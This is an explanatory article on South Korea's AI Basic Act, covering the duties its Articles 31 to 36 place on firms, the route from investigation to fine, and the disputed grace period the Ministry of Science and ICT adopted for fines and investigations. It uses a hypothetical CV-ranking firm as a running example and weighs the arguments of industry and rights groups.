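# The dispute over a grace period for fines under South Korea's AI Basic Act

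## What the Act requires and when a breach can be fined

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts its detailed rules and enforces it. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, though the Act's duties still apply. Industry groups had asked for a longer and fuller delay. Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission, the state's rights watchdog, opposed delay and wanted stronger duties. The effect of the ministry's promise depends on which breaches the Act penalizes. Only some of its duties bind firms, and a breach can lead directly to a fine for only two of them.

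### How the Act came about

A first merged bill cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the failure to objections from civic groups and the Human Rights Commission to a clause that would have let firms launch first and face regulation later. (Sangchul Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who has campaigned for changes to the Act.) *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the vote by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists 19 bills filed in the next Assembly: five from the party then in government, twelve from the opposition and two joint ones. The science committee merged the 19 in November 2024, and the full Assembly passed the result on 26 December 2024, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's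 Framework Act on the Development of AI* notes that the bill had wide support from both sides. Members knew the text was rough, and according to Park, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee urged them to pass it first and amend it later. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) describes it as the first statute anywhere to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework. The promotional part is longer and has articles on training data, data centres, start-ups, specialist staff and exports. Park writes that ministry officials have informally implied that promotion was the main aim, and that they accepted regulation because they needed the votes of progressive lawmakers and the agreement of citizen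 groups. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles in the current text, of which six, Articles 31 to 36, put duties on firms.

### Who owes duties, and to whom

Several of those duties apply only to high-impact AI. The definition in Article 2, in the translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), has two parts. The system must have the potential to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly, and someone must be using it in one of ten listed areas:

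- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school

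The government can add further areas through the enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in what the Act leaves open.

The area an AI system falls in depends on where the AI is used, not on the firm's industry. In 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a newspaper column on the term "high-impact AI", the lawyer Lee Geun-woo gives the example of a car-parts maker whose AI falls in the hiring area if the company uses it to screen job applicants. Hiring tools then differ in whether they meet the requirement of a significant impact. Software that corrects typing errors in a CV only helps a human reader, while software that scores and ranks applicants in effect decides who drops out. Lee doubts that a manager's signature under the ranking would change that.

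The duties fall on "AI business operators", who are either developers or deployers. A developer develops AI and supplies it; Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives Naver and OpenAI as examples. A deployer offers a product or service that runs on a developer's AI, as the Korean company Wrtn does with its writing service. A user receives the AI product or service. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is a user, and has no duties under the Act. An affected person is someone whose life, safety or rights the system affects, whether or not they use it. *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (김, 2026), an interview with a digital-rights advocate, gives the examples of a patient whose scan goes through a cancer-detection tool and an applicant whom a hiring system assesses.

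With a chatbot, the user and the affected person are usually the same individual, but in hiring they are different. Park describes a chain in which one firm builds a recruitment tool, a second resells it, and a third uses it to choose staff from among job applicants. On the ministry's interpretation, the third firm is a user. Most of the Act's protective duties are owed to users, which here means the employer, so the applicant has to rely largely on Article 35, the weakest of the six.

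### The six articles

Article 31 imposes three binding transparency duties. An operator that provides a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must notify users in advance that it runs on such AI (paragraph 1). An operator that provides generative AI must indicate that its output was produced by generative AI (paragraph 2). If an AI system produces sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from the real thing, the operator must notify users of this or indicate it in a way they can clearly recognise, with some latitude for works of art (paragraph 3). Park considers paragraphs 2 and 3 largely overlapping because of a drafting error. He also points out a larger gap, which is that the article does not cover end users, who make most deepfakes.

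**Article 32** covers the safety of very large models. If the computation used to train an AI system reaches the threshold set by the enforcement decree, the operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. These duties are also binding, but they apply to very few companies.

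**Article 33** requires operators to review whether their AI is high-impact before providing an AI product or service. An operator that is unsure may ask the ministry for confirmation. Lee stresses that only the request is optional, because firms tend to read the whole article as advice. He recommends keeping a written record even when a firm concludes that its AI is not high-impact, because without one the firm cannot prove that it carried out the review.

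**Article 34** holds the core of the high-impact regime. The operator must

- draw up and run a risk management plan;
- draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- draw up and run a plan for protecting users;
- put human beings in charge of managing and overseeing the system;
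- keep documents that show what it has done on all this.

The national AI committee can add to the list. These measures are binding, but the ministry may only "recommend" that operators follow the detailed content it publishes for each one. A firm that has taken equivalent measures, as the decree defines them, counts as having complied.

**Article 35**, on impact assessment, says only that an operator "shall endeavor" to assess in advance how a high-impact product or service will affect people's fundamental rights. It uses an incentive instead of a sanction, requiring public bodies to give priority in their purchasing to products that have been assessed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls this use of procurement relatively novel. The incentive may influence companies that sell to the state, but a private lender or recruiter with no public customers has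 little to gain from it.

**Article 36** requires foreign operators with no address or place of business in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry if their turnover or user numbers exceed certain thresholds. The representative submits the safety results under Article 32, requests confirmation under Article 33 and supports the measures under Article 34.

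### From suspicion to fine

The usual route to a fine has four steps. First, the ministry discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a report or complaint. It can then open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40, in which officials may demand data, enter the premises and examine business records. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the firm to stop or correct it. The firm faces a fine under Article 43 only if it disobeys that order. The fine is administrative rather than criminal and can reach 30 million won, roughly US$20,000.

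A firm that obeys the ministry's order to correct a breach therefore pays no fine for it. Suppose a company sells a system for ranking job applicants and has no risk management plan. Someone complains, officials inspect, the ministry orders the company to draw up a plan, and it does. The case then ends without a fine, however long the company had gone without a plan.

Shin & Kim reads Articles 40 and 43 as giving three grounds for a fine: failure to give the advance notice required by Article 31(1), failure to appoint a representative under Article 36(1), and failure to obey an order under Article 40(3). The first two failures can be fined without an earlier order. Article 40 allows investigations into a different set of duties: labelling output under Article 31(2) and (3), the safety of very large models under Article 32(1) and (2), and the measures for high-impact AI under Article 34(1).

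| Provision | Duty | Force | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Advance notice that a service uses high-impact or generative AI | Binding | Direct fine |
| 31(2)–(3) | Labelling of AI output, including realistic fakes | Binding | Investigation, order, fine if the firm disobeys |
| 32(1)–(2) | Risk management for very large models, report to the ministry | Binding | Investigation, order, fine if the firm disobeys |
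| 33(1) | Review of whether a system is high-impact | Binding | No order or fine for this breach alone |
| 34(1) | Measures for high-impact AI | Binding | Investigation, order, fine if the firm disobeys |
| 35(1) | Impact assessment | Effort only | None |
| 36(1) | Domestic representative for large foreign operators | Binding | Direct fine |

Summaries in English often blur the first two rows. The Future of Privacy Forum lists failure to meet "notification obligations related to high-impact AI or generative AI systems" as one ground for a fine, which a reader could easily take to include labels on pictures and video. The mistake is easy to make because Article 31 uses the verb "notify" in both paragraph 1 and paragraph 3, but only a breach of paragraph 1 carries a direct fine. If a company tells customers at sign-up that its image generator runs on AI but then leaves the pictures unmarked,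 it has met the paragraph 1 duty and can't be fined directly for the missing marks. The ministry can, however, immediately fine a company for a missing notice on a service that everybody knows to be AI, which is a little odd because an unlabelled deepfake can deceive far more people.

The sources also differ on a smaller point. The law firm Cooley lists "refusing government inspections" as a ground for a fine, but Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum do not. Shin & Kim's list is safer to rely on because it cites the relevant paragraphs.

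Article 33 requires firms to check whether their systems are high-impact, but the Act sets no separate penalty for failing to do so. A firm that skips the check is at risk only if its system turns out to be high-impact, because it has then probably neglected Article 34 as well, and an investigation could reveal that. The incentive to classify honestly therefore depends on the prospect of an investigation.

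The power to investigate had been contentious from the start. When the Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December 2024, the conservative lawmaker Park Jun-tae objected that this power was not in the original bills and was added only in the merged text, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. By April 2025, start-ups feared that a single investigation could cripple them, as the same newspaper reported in *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. The worry makes sense because an investigation takes up staff time, opens internal records to officials, and can end in an order that halts a service. For most companies of any size, that would cost more than the maximum fine of 30 million won.

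For the high-impact duties, suspending investigations prevents fines as surely as suspending the fines themselves, because a firm can be fined only for disobeying a corrective order, and the ministry issues an order only after an investigation confirms a breach. Suspending investigations also spares firms the inspections and corrective orders that officials could still impose if they had promised only not to fine. Breaches of the advance-notice and domestic-representative duties can be fined directly, so a halt to investigations leaves those fines in place, and only a promise about fines helps the firm. Shin & Kim describes the grace period as covering investigations, the resulting corrective orders and fines, so it prevents both kinds of fine outside the exceptional cases in which the ministry will still investigate.

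## Postponing the duties or only the penalties

A government that wants to be lenient with firms under a new law can postpone the duties themselves. It can also let the duties take effect but postpone investigations, or investigate as usual and postpone only the fines. South Korean lawmakers, lobbyists and officials proposed versions of all three between February 2025 and January 2026. Reports often called them all a "grace period", which makes them easy to confuse.

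A hypothetical firm illustrates the difference between postponing the duties and postponing only the penalties. The firm sells AI software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It does not tell its client companies that the software uses AI, and it has no risk management plan.

### What the firm owes under the Act as written

The client companies are the users, so the firm owes them advance notice under Article 31(1). Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the decree waives the notice where the use of AI is apparent, for instance from the product's name or the text on its screens. If nothing about this product reveals the AI, the firm can be fined immediately for the missing notice, but can be fined for the missing plan only if it disobeys a corrective order. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that firms are fined only when they ignore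 an order, which would give this firm a chance to add the notice first. The example follows Shin & Kim's reading of the Act, which conflicts with Jie's account and is more detailed.

Both duties depend on whether the software is high-impact, since a program that scores CVs need not be generative. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the ministry's reading of the term in January 2026 excluded cases in which humans intervene in the final decision. Jie reports that the government considered no domestic service high-impact yet. Under the ministry's reading, a firm whose clients have a recruiter make the final choice might need neither the notice nor the plan.

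Lee Geun-woo, the lawyer who doubted that a signature under a ranking changes much, points out that the ministry's guidelines take into account how far a human really intervenes. He adds that a system that gives the recruiter only an approve button creates a record that the human's part was a formality. The point was still unsettled in November 2026. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), a report on a legal seminar in Seoul, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argues that when staff consult an AI score, someone has to establish how much it affected the result, and that the Act's criteria for this need to be clearer. To keep the example simple, suppose the clients reject everyone below a cut-off without opening their CVs, so that the software counts as high-impact on the strict reading too.

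### From Hwang's bill to the September plan

Industry asked for a delay early. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports a call for a two-to-three-year grace period at a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, where Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, appeared.

In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, the largest party in the Assembly, turned the idea into a bill. According to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), she and her co-sponsors wanted to delay Articles 31 to 35 by three years, until January 2029. She worried that early regulation might make the country miss its chance to become an AI power.

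Hwang's bill would have postponed the duties themselves. The CV firm would not have had to notify its clients or have a plan until 2029, so officials would have had no breach to investigate or fine before then. The postponement did not cover Article 36, so a large foreign seller of the same software would still have had to appoint a domestic representative from January 2026.

The bill did not achieve its aim, since Articles 31 to 35 came into force on schedule with the rest of the Act. The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect, but Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists only changes concerning the national AI committee, support for specialist staff and the use of AI in the public sector. It is unclear whether Hwang's bill was ever formally withdrawn or voted down.

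Lawmakers have since turned to other issues. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Those the article describes would add to or reduce firms' duties, but none would change a starting date. One would classify AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact, while another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling.

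Meanwhile, the ministry had found another way to give firms relief. In June 2025 it reported to the new president's planning team that it might suspend the Act's provision on fines for some time. Citing a copy of the report, Yoo (2025) writes in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* that the ministry expected this to have a similar effect to "delaying the relevant provision". If the relevant provision is the one on fines, the claim is close to a truism. If it means the duties, the claim is only half right, because the CV firm would be spared fines but would still have to meet its duties.

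The ministry's claim is fairly accurate for the missing notice, because without the fine the firm faces no consequences from the ministry. The missing plan is different, because officials could still investigate the firm and order it to write one.

A duty in force can also affect contracts between companies. Lee advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to see the developer's decision on whether the AI is high-impact, along with the supporting documents. A client that followed this advice would ask the CV firm for documents the firm does not have. Under Hwang's bill, the client would have had much less reason to ask.

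On 8 September 2025 the ministry released a draft of the decree and chose to postpone fines rather than duties. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that the regulatory articles would apply from January 2026, with a grace period for fines.

A briefing on 17 September gave the first details of the grace period, which would last at least one year. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, officials could still investigate and issue corrective orders during that time but would not impose fines. The terms might also differ by industry and company size. The January version, as Digital Today and Shin & Kim describe it, has no such differences.

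Under the September plan, officials could have inspected the CV firm and ordered it to draw up a risk management plan. The firm could have ignored the order without paying a fine during the grace period, but this would have been risky because the ministry would already have had the breach on record when fines resumed. The missing notice would have had no consequence in the meantime.

### How investigations came to be deferred

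The plan still covered only fines when the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree for formal comment on 12 November. In the accompanying notice, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry promised at least a year without fines and said it was still gathering opinions on how the period should work and how long it should last.

On 24 December, after the comment period, the ministry again refused to suspend the duties. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry promised "flexible enforcement" and a temporary suspension of fines. By promising flexible enforcement, the ministry may have hinted at what came next, but it did not commit to stop investigating.

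That commitment came in the last days before the Act took effect, when officials briefed reporters on 20 January 2026 and the ministry made its announcement the next day. Digital Today reports that the grace period of at least one year covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines, and that officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, after deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. So the ministry seems to have extended the promise to investigations between late December and 20 January, at least in public.

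The ministry said it wanted to reduce confusion among firms and give them time to prepare. But in November it had already cited the need for preparation time as grounds for deferring fines alone, so this does not explain why it later deferred investigations too. The most likely explanation is pressure from industry, which had complained at the February 2025 hearing about the power to investigate.

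The ministry had tried a smaller remedy first. Its draft decree let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for an improper purpose. This would protect the CV firm from a competitor's malicious complaint but not from an honest one by a rejected applicant. The September plan was also awkward because an investigation could put a firm to a lot of trouble and end in an order it could ignore without penalty. It is unclear whether officials saw it that way.

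The table follows the CV firm through the main versions.

| Version | Are the two duties in force? | Missing notice | Missing risk management plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as written | Yes | Fine possible at once | Investigation and order, then a fine if the firm disobeys |
| Hwang's bill, April 2025 | Not until January 2029 | No breach | No breach |
| Plans of September and November 2025 | Yes | No fine for at least a year | Investigation and order possible, no fine for at least a year |
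| Version of January 2026 | Yes | No fine for at least a year | No investigation for at least a year unless there is grave harm, and no fine |

In practice, the January version leaves the firm in nearly the same position as Hwang's bill would have, though for a shorter guaranteed period. The law still requires the notice and the plan, but officials will not come to check unless something goes badly wrong.

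### When officials will still investigate

Jie says the government will not investigate during the grace period and does not mention the exceptions. Digital Today, Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, all include the exceptions. Shin & Kim introduces deaths and human rights violations with "such as", so the list looks open-ended, and the ministry decides which other cases are serious enough.

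Harm in hiring is much harder to notice without an investigation than a patient's death after an AI system misreads a scan. If the CV software consistently ranked women below equally qualified men, that could well count as a human rights violation, because the ministry's November notice, in its examples for impact assessments, lists sex discrimination against job seekers as a violation of the right to equality. But a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. The pattern is in the records of the firm and its clients, which officials would normally obtain through an investigation. Under the January policy, they investigate only once the harm is known.

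The missing notice would not have helped her either, because the firm owes it to the client companies. According to 김, Kang similarly says that loan applicants can challenge a result or seek redress only if they know that AI was involved.

It is also unclear whether fines would apply during the grace period in cases of grave harm. The International Trade Administration applies the exception to both investigations and fines, while Digital Today and Shin & Kim apply it only to investigations. Under the narrower wording, officials could investigate the CV firm for discrimination and order it to adopt a plan, but the firm might not be fined for refusing. The ministry seems unlikely to accept this in a case serious enough to investigate, but the published descriptions do not rule it out.

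### A policy without an end date

The grace period appears to be an enforcement policy that the ministry has announced, with no basis in the decree. The November notice describes it as something the ministry "plans to operate" and leaves it out of the attached list of the decree's main provisions. Shin & Kim's update, written after the final decree took effect, cites an article of the decree for each of the main duties but cites two ministry press releases for the grace period.

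Hwang's bill would have needed a vote in the Assembly, and ending her delay early would have needed another, whereas the ministry can extend its own policy by announcement. The ministry promised "at least" one year, so if the year runs from the day the Act took effect, the earliest end date is 22 January 2027. It has set no latest end date. According to Jie, officials said in January 2026 that they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. One commentator has called the grace period "multi-year", which may turn out to be true but is more than the ministry has promised.

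The same flexibility makes the policy less secure for firms. The Act's articles on investigations and fines remain in force, and the ministry could narrow its promise as easily as it widened it in January. If officials fined a firm early, it could object that it had relied on a public promise, but that promise rests on a press release, and no provision in the Act would bar the fine. The announcements, as reported, also contain no amnesty, and they do not say whether the ministry may later fine a firm for a notice it failed to give in 2026. Lee tells companies that the government has deferred the sanction but not the duty, and the International Trade Administration advises American firms to check their compliance before they launch in South Korea.

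It makes sense for the CV firm to deal with the notice now. Putting it in the contract or user manual takes little work, and failing to give it is the breach that can bring a fine without warning once the grace period ends. The plan and the other measures under Article 34 will take longer, and the decree requires the firm to keep the documents for five years. A firm that waits to start until the ministry announces an end date may not be ready in time.

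### Will the period end in January 2027?

As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced an end to the grace period or an extension. Press coverage that autumn dealt mostly with how unclear the duties still were. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact.

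The ministry is also rewriting the guidelines that firms would need in order to comply. According to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), a newspaper report of 17 September, the government is revising the criteria for high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or in the first half of 2027 at the latest. On 6 November 서울신문 reported that the government's wider plan for AI legislation relies first on the Act and other existing laws, and adds separate laws only for gaps such as defence.

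The January target coincides with the earliest end of the grace period. If the ministry met the target and ended the period at once, the CV firm would have a few weeks at most to study the new criteria before officials could investigate. If the revision were delayed until June and the period still ended in January, the firm would face investigations under criteria the ministry was still replacing. Either outcome would work against the ministry's stated aim of reducing confusion, so an extension seems more likely than not, at least for high-impact AI. The ministry could also return to its September 2025 idea of setting different terms for different industries or sizes of firm.

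## The arguments for and against withholding fines

Most of the arguments that could be used to justify an extension date from 2025. Supporters of delay argued that firms could not interpret the rules, that start-ups were unprepared, that South Korea would be regulating ahead of its rivals, and that competitors could abuse complaints. But few of them asked for a year without fines, which is what the ministry granted. Some wanted the duties suspended and others wanted the Act rewritten, so their arguments can be sound and still give little support to withholding fines.

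### Rules that firms cannot interpret

Park Seong-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association put this argument to the National Assembly's hearing on 25 February 2025. According to Asia Business Daily, he wanted the promotional articles to go ahead first and the regulatory ones to follow in phases, with a grace period of two to three years. He argued that "high-impact" was hard to define, and that firms would struggle to respond quickly in a changing market if officials settled its meaning through lower-level rules and interpretation. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, also told the hearing that the problem was uncertain concepts such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", but the newspaper does not report him asking for a delay.

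The meaning of "high-impact" is uncertain, but that affects only part of the Act. A company that offers an image generator knows that it offers generative AI, and it must give users advance notice however "high-impact" is defined. Choi's point is therefore a much stronger argument for delaying fines on hiring and lending tools than on image generators, though the ministry is withholding fines for both.

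A firm that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact can also ask the ministry for confirmation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group, objected in its comments on the September 2025 draft decree that an answer could take 60 days, and in some cases 90. It proposed shielding a firm from liability if the firm reasonably judges that its AI is not high-impact and launches before the ministry answers, even if the ministry later disagrees. This would address the problem more precisely than a general delay, because it would protect only firms that had tried to classify their AI.

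Time alone has not made the rules clear either. In the autumn of 2026, people still disagreed about whether the Act covers AI that a company uses only internally. *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, proposed 19 changes and complained that in-house AI faces the same regulation as services for customers. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who spoke at the November seminar in Seoul, worried that such AI might fall outside the Act. 김 reports her warning that a lender that screens applicants with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an AI business operator.

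Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that the criteria for "significant impact" belong in binding legislation instead of ministry notices. If he is right, the grace period helps only if lawmakers use it to write those criteria. The halt to investigations may even delay clarification of the rules, since corrective orders would have shown firms how the ministry applies the high-impact duties to real products.

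A better argument for a short delay is that the rules came late. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, made this argument in an opinion it sent to the ministry on 22 December 2025, the last day for comments on the draft decree and one month before the Act took effect. Firms would have less than a month to adapt their compliance programmes and technical safeguards to rules that were not yet final, and the ministry had changed one of the labelling rules as recently as November. The late rules justify a grace period of some months, whatever one thinks of the Act, but not one of three years.

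### Start-ups that were not ready

The main evidence on readiness for the Act is a survey of 101 AI start-ups that Startup Alliance, which supports Korean start-ups, published on 3 December 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, 2% (two firms) had a response plan and were preparing, 48.5% (49 firms) did not know the details and were not prepared, and another 48.5% (49 firms) knew of the law but had not done enough. These figures leave one firm unaccounted for.

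The 98% figure combines firms that knew little about the Act with firms that may have taken some steps. As reported, the question also did not distinguish between firms by their legal duties. A start-up that runs a chatbot on another company's model may need little more than a notice and a label, and could comply without having what it would consider a response plan.

The survey also asked which provisions would restrict companies most:

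| Provision | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety certification | 27.7% |
| Transparency about datasets | 23.8% |
| Designation, registration and verification of high-risk AI | 17.8% |
| Labelling of generative AI output | 15.8% |

The most common answer is surprising because failing to have high-impact AI certified in advance is not among the grounds for a fine. Article 30(3), which BSA quotes in an earlier opinion of October 2025, requires operators only to "endeavour" to obtain this certification. Withholding fines therefore gives firms no relief from this duty. Many start-ups may have misread the Act, which would be a reason for better guidance, or they may have expected customers to demand certificates anyway.

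The December figures may also reflect answers given in September. Startup Alliance ran an online survey on AI policy from 10 to 19 September 2025, also of 101 AI start-ups. The matching number suggests but does not prove that the figures come from this survey. If so, the firms answered within days of the first draft decree, and the figures show very little about readiness in December. The firms would also have known, or been able to know, that the ministry had already announced it would withhold fines. A start-up with few engineers might sensibly have put off preparing, and the survey cannot separate firms that were unable to prepare from firms that saw no hurry.

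The 2% figure nevertheless came up again on 6 January 2026, when Startup Alliance held a roundtable at the Assembly with Hwang Jung-a, the lawmaker behind the bill to suspend the duties. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports that the industry's message there was "still not ready".

Startup Alliance warned in its December report that deferring investigations or keeping fines small would not sufficiently resolve the regulatory risk. Respondents most often named unclear standards, including the definition of generative AI, as the burden, which suggests that start-ups needed clear rules more than extra time.

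### Regulating ahead of rivals

Park Seong-ho told the February hearing that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect, and that enforcing the regulatory part first could burden the whole industry. Later that year, foreign industry groups and ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, made related arguments about competitiveness and trade. Most of their requests concerned the content of the rules, although commentators can easily cite their papers as support for delay.

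| Paper | Request on timing | Main requests on content |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2025 | A grace period before fines, with warnings or corrective guidance meanwhile | Narrow the definition of an AI system, rewrite Articles 31 to 36 |
| BSA, October 2025 | None | No compulsory outside certification, limits on investigations |
| CCIA, late 2025 | No enforcement for at least six months, preferably a year | Drop the computing threshold, move transparency duties to deployers |
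| BSA, December 2025 | Suspend Articles 31 to 36 | As in October for investigations, plus withdrawal of the November change on labelling |

The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, which meets CCIA's preferred length. ITIF also got a grace period, but it had proposed warnings during that time and strong enforcement afterwards. The September 2025 plan, which included corrective orders but no fines, was closer to that proposal than the final version. Only BSA's December opinion asked for the Act's duties to be suspended.

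A grace period would not change the law's content, though it would leave time to negotiate the changes that have been requested. CCIA's main trade complaint, for example, is about the safety duties for very large models, which apply above a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. CCIA says this threshold would mostly cover American developers and exclude Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3. It argues that this could conflict with South Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its free trade agreement with the United States. If the threshold is discriminatory, delaying fines will not fix it, and the same problem will remain in 2027. CCIA also concedes that the duties are "not onerous" and match what the industry already does voluntarily, which makes it hard to argue that firms need a year to meet them.

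When Park Seong-ho mentioned American tariffs at the hearing, he was talking about the Fair Trade Commission's plans to regulate online platforms. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the AI Basic Act itself would provoke the United States.

In December 2025 BSA cited the European Commission's proposal to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI as a sign of growing international caution. The EU has since delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, according to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column on compliance by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026). The EU kept 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its transparency duties, which include telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

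The EU postponed the duties themselves, which South Korea had rejected doing, but only for high-risk AI. If the grace period ended in January 2027, South Korea could enforce its rules on hiring and lending more than ten months before the EU's comparable rules began to apply. The worry about regulating first therefore has some merit for those rules.

For transparency, however, the EU's timetable gives no reason to extend South Korea's pause on fines for missing notices. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the EU's powers to enforce its transparency duties and its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2026. South Korea was still withholding fines for missing notices at that time. A Korean company that sells a chatbot in Europe has to prepare for the European rules anyway, so a pause at home saves it little.

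### Complaints as a weapon

Because a complaint can start an investigation, critics quoted at the time of the hearing feared that a company could bring inspectors into a rival's office by filing a false report. Park Seong-ho acknowledged the ministry's assurance that it would use its power to investigate as little as possible, but he asked for care to avoid infringing firms' rights. ITIF wanted the decree to limit data requests to what officials need to check compliance.

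BSA went further in both its opinions, asking that officials investigate only with reasonable grounds to believe that a breach had occurred, and enter premises only with a court's prior permission. It also objected that the draft decree made an exception for complaints made for an improper purpose without saying how to judge whether a purpose was improper. It argued that a company with data centres and laboratories in South Korea would risk having them inspected on the basis of a complaint alone.

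These are reasonable requests, and a court's permission would protect companies permanently, not just for the length of a grace period. BSA argued for suspending the duties instead, because withholding fines alone would still leave companies facing inspections, corrective orders, exposure of sensitive information and damage to their reputations. A month later the ministry also halted most investigations, which greatly weakened that objection.

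Holding back investigations hurts people with honest complaints. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, an interview with Jang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, notes in its introduction that people are often less aware of the risks of AI that works invisibly in hiring, welfare and finance. For the few who do notice a problem, a complaint does little if officials will not investigate it. It is also hard to tell how common malicious complaints would be, because the critics raised the danger before the Act took effect and the ministry has held back most investigations since.

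### What the rights groups opposed

The National Human Rights Commission's best-known intervention concerned Hwang's bill, although the commission is often counted among the opponents of the grace period. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that on 1 September 2025 the commission announced a resolution asking the Speaker of the Assembly for "careful consideration" of the bill. The commission argued that the regulatory articles were needed to ensure transparency, safety and reliability from an AI system's planning through its operation.

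The commission's resolution opposed suspending the duties, and the ministry's plan, published a week later, kept them while withholding fines. The commission's reasoning could also apply to fines, since duties may achieve little if they are not enforced.

On 29 December 2025, fifteen civil-society organisations issued a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. The signatories included the Digital Justice Network, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the digital committee of the lawyers' group MINBYUN and the Institute for Digital Rights. The statement backs the commission's eight recommendations on the draft decree. It does not mention the withheld fines, either in its account of the recommendations or in its own criticisms. The simplest explanation is that the groups were commenting on the decree, which does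 not contain the grace period.

One of the groups' demands was that the government delete the decree's exceptions to investigations, on the grounds that the Act gave the ministry no authority to create them. Three weeks later the ministry suspended nearly all investigations by announcement, with even less legal basis than a decree. The groups' objection seems to apply more strongly to the suspension, though they could not have had it in mind.

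The groups also complained about whose views the ministry was listening to. It held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, and the groups inferred that the session was mainly for industry. They had no record of the discussion, so this is a suspicion, though it is consistent with the ministry's promise of "flexible enforcement" that same day.

*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) quotes a broader complaint from civil society groups in November that the regulation was "virtually non-existent". That could easily cover withheld fines, but it does not mention them specifically. The public record therefore shows clear opposition to suspending the duties and to weakening them through the decree, but much less evidence that these groups campaigned against withholding fines.

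### Whether a deferred fine deters anyone

Privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min attacks the grace period directly in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min, who is counsel at the compliance firm VeraSafe and represents the International Association of Privacy Professionals in South Korea, argues that the September draft made regulation largely symbolic. The ministry would impose no fines during the grace period, and in Min's view the maximum fine afterwards, 30 million won, would still be too small to matter.

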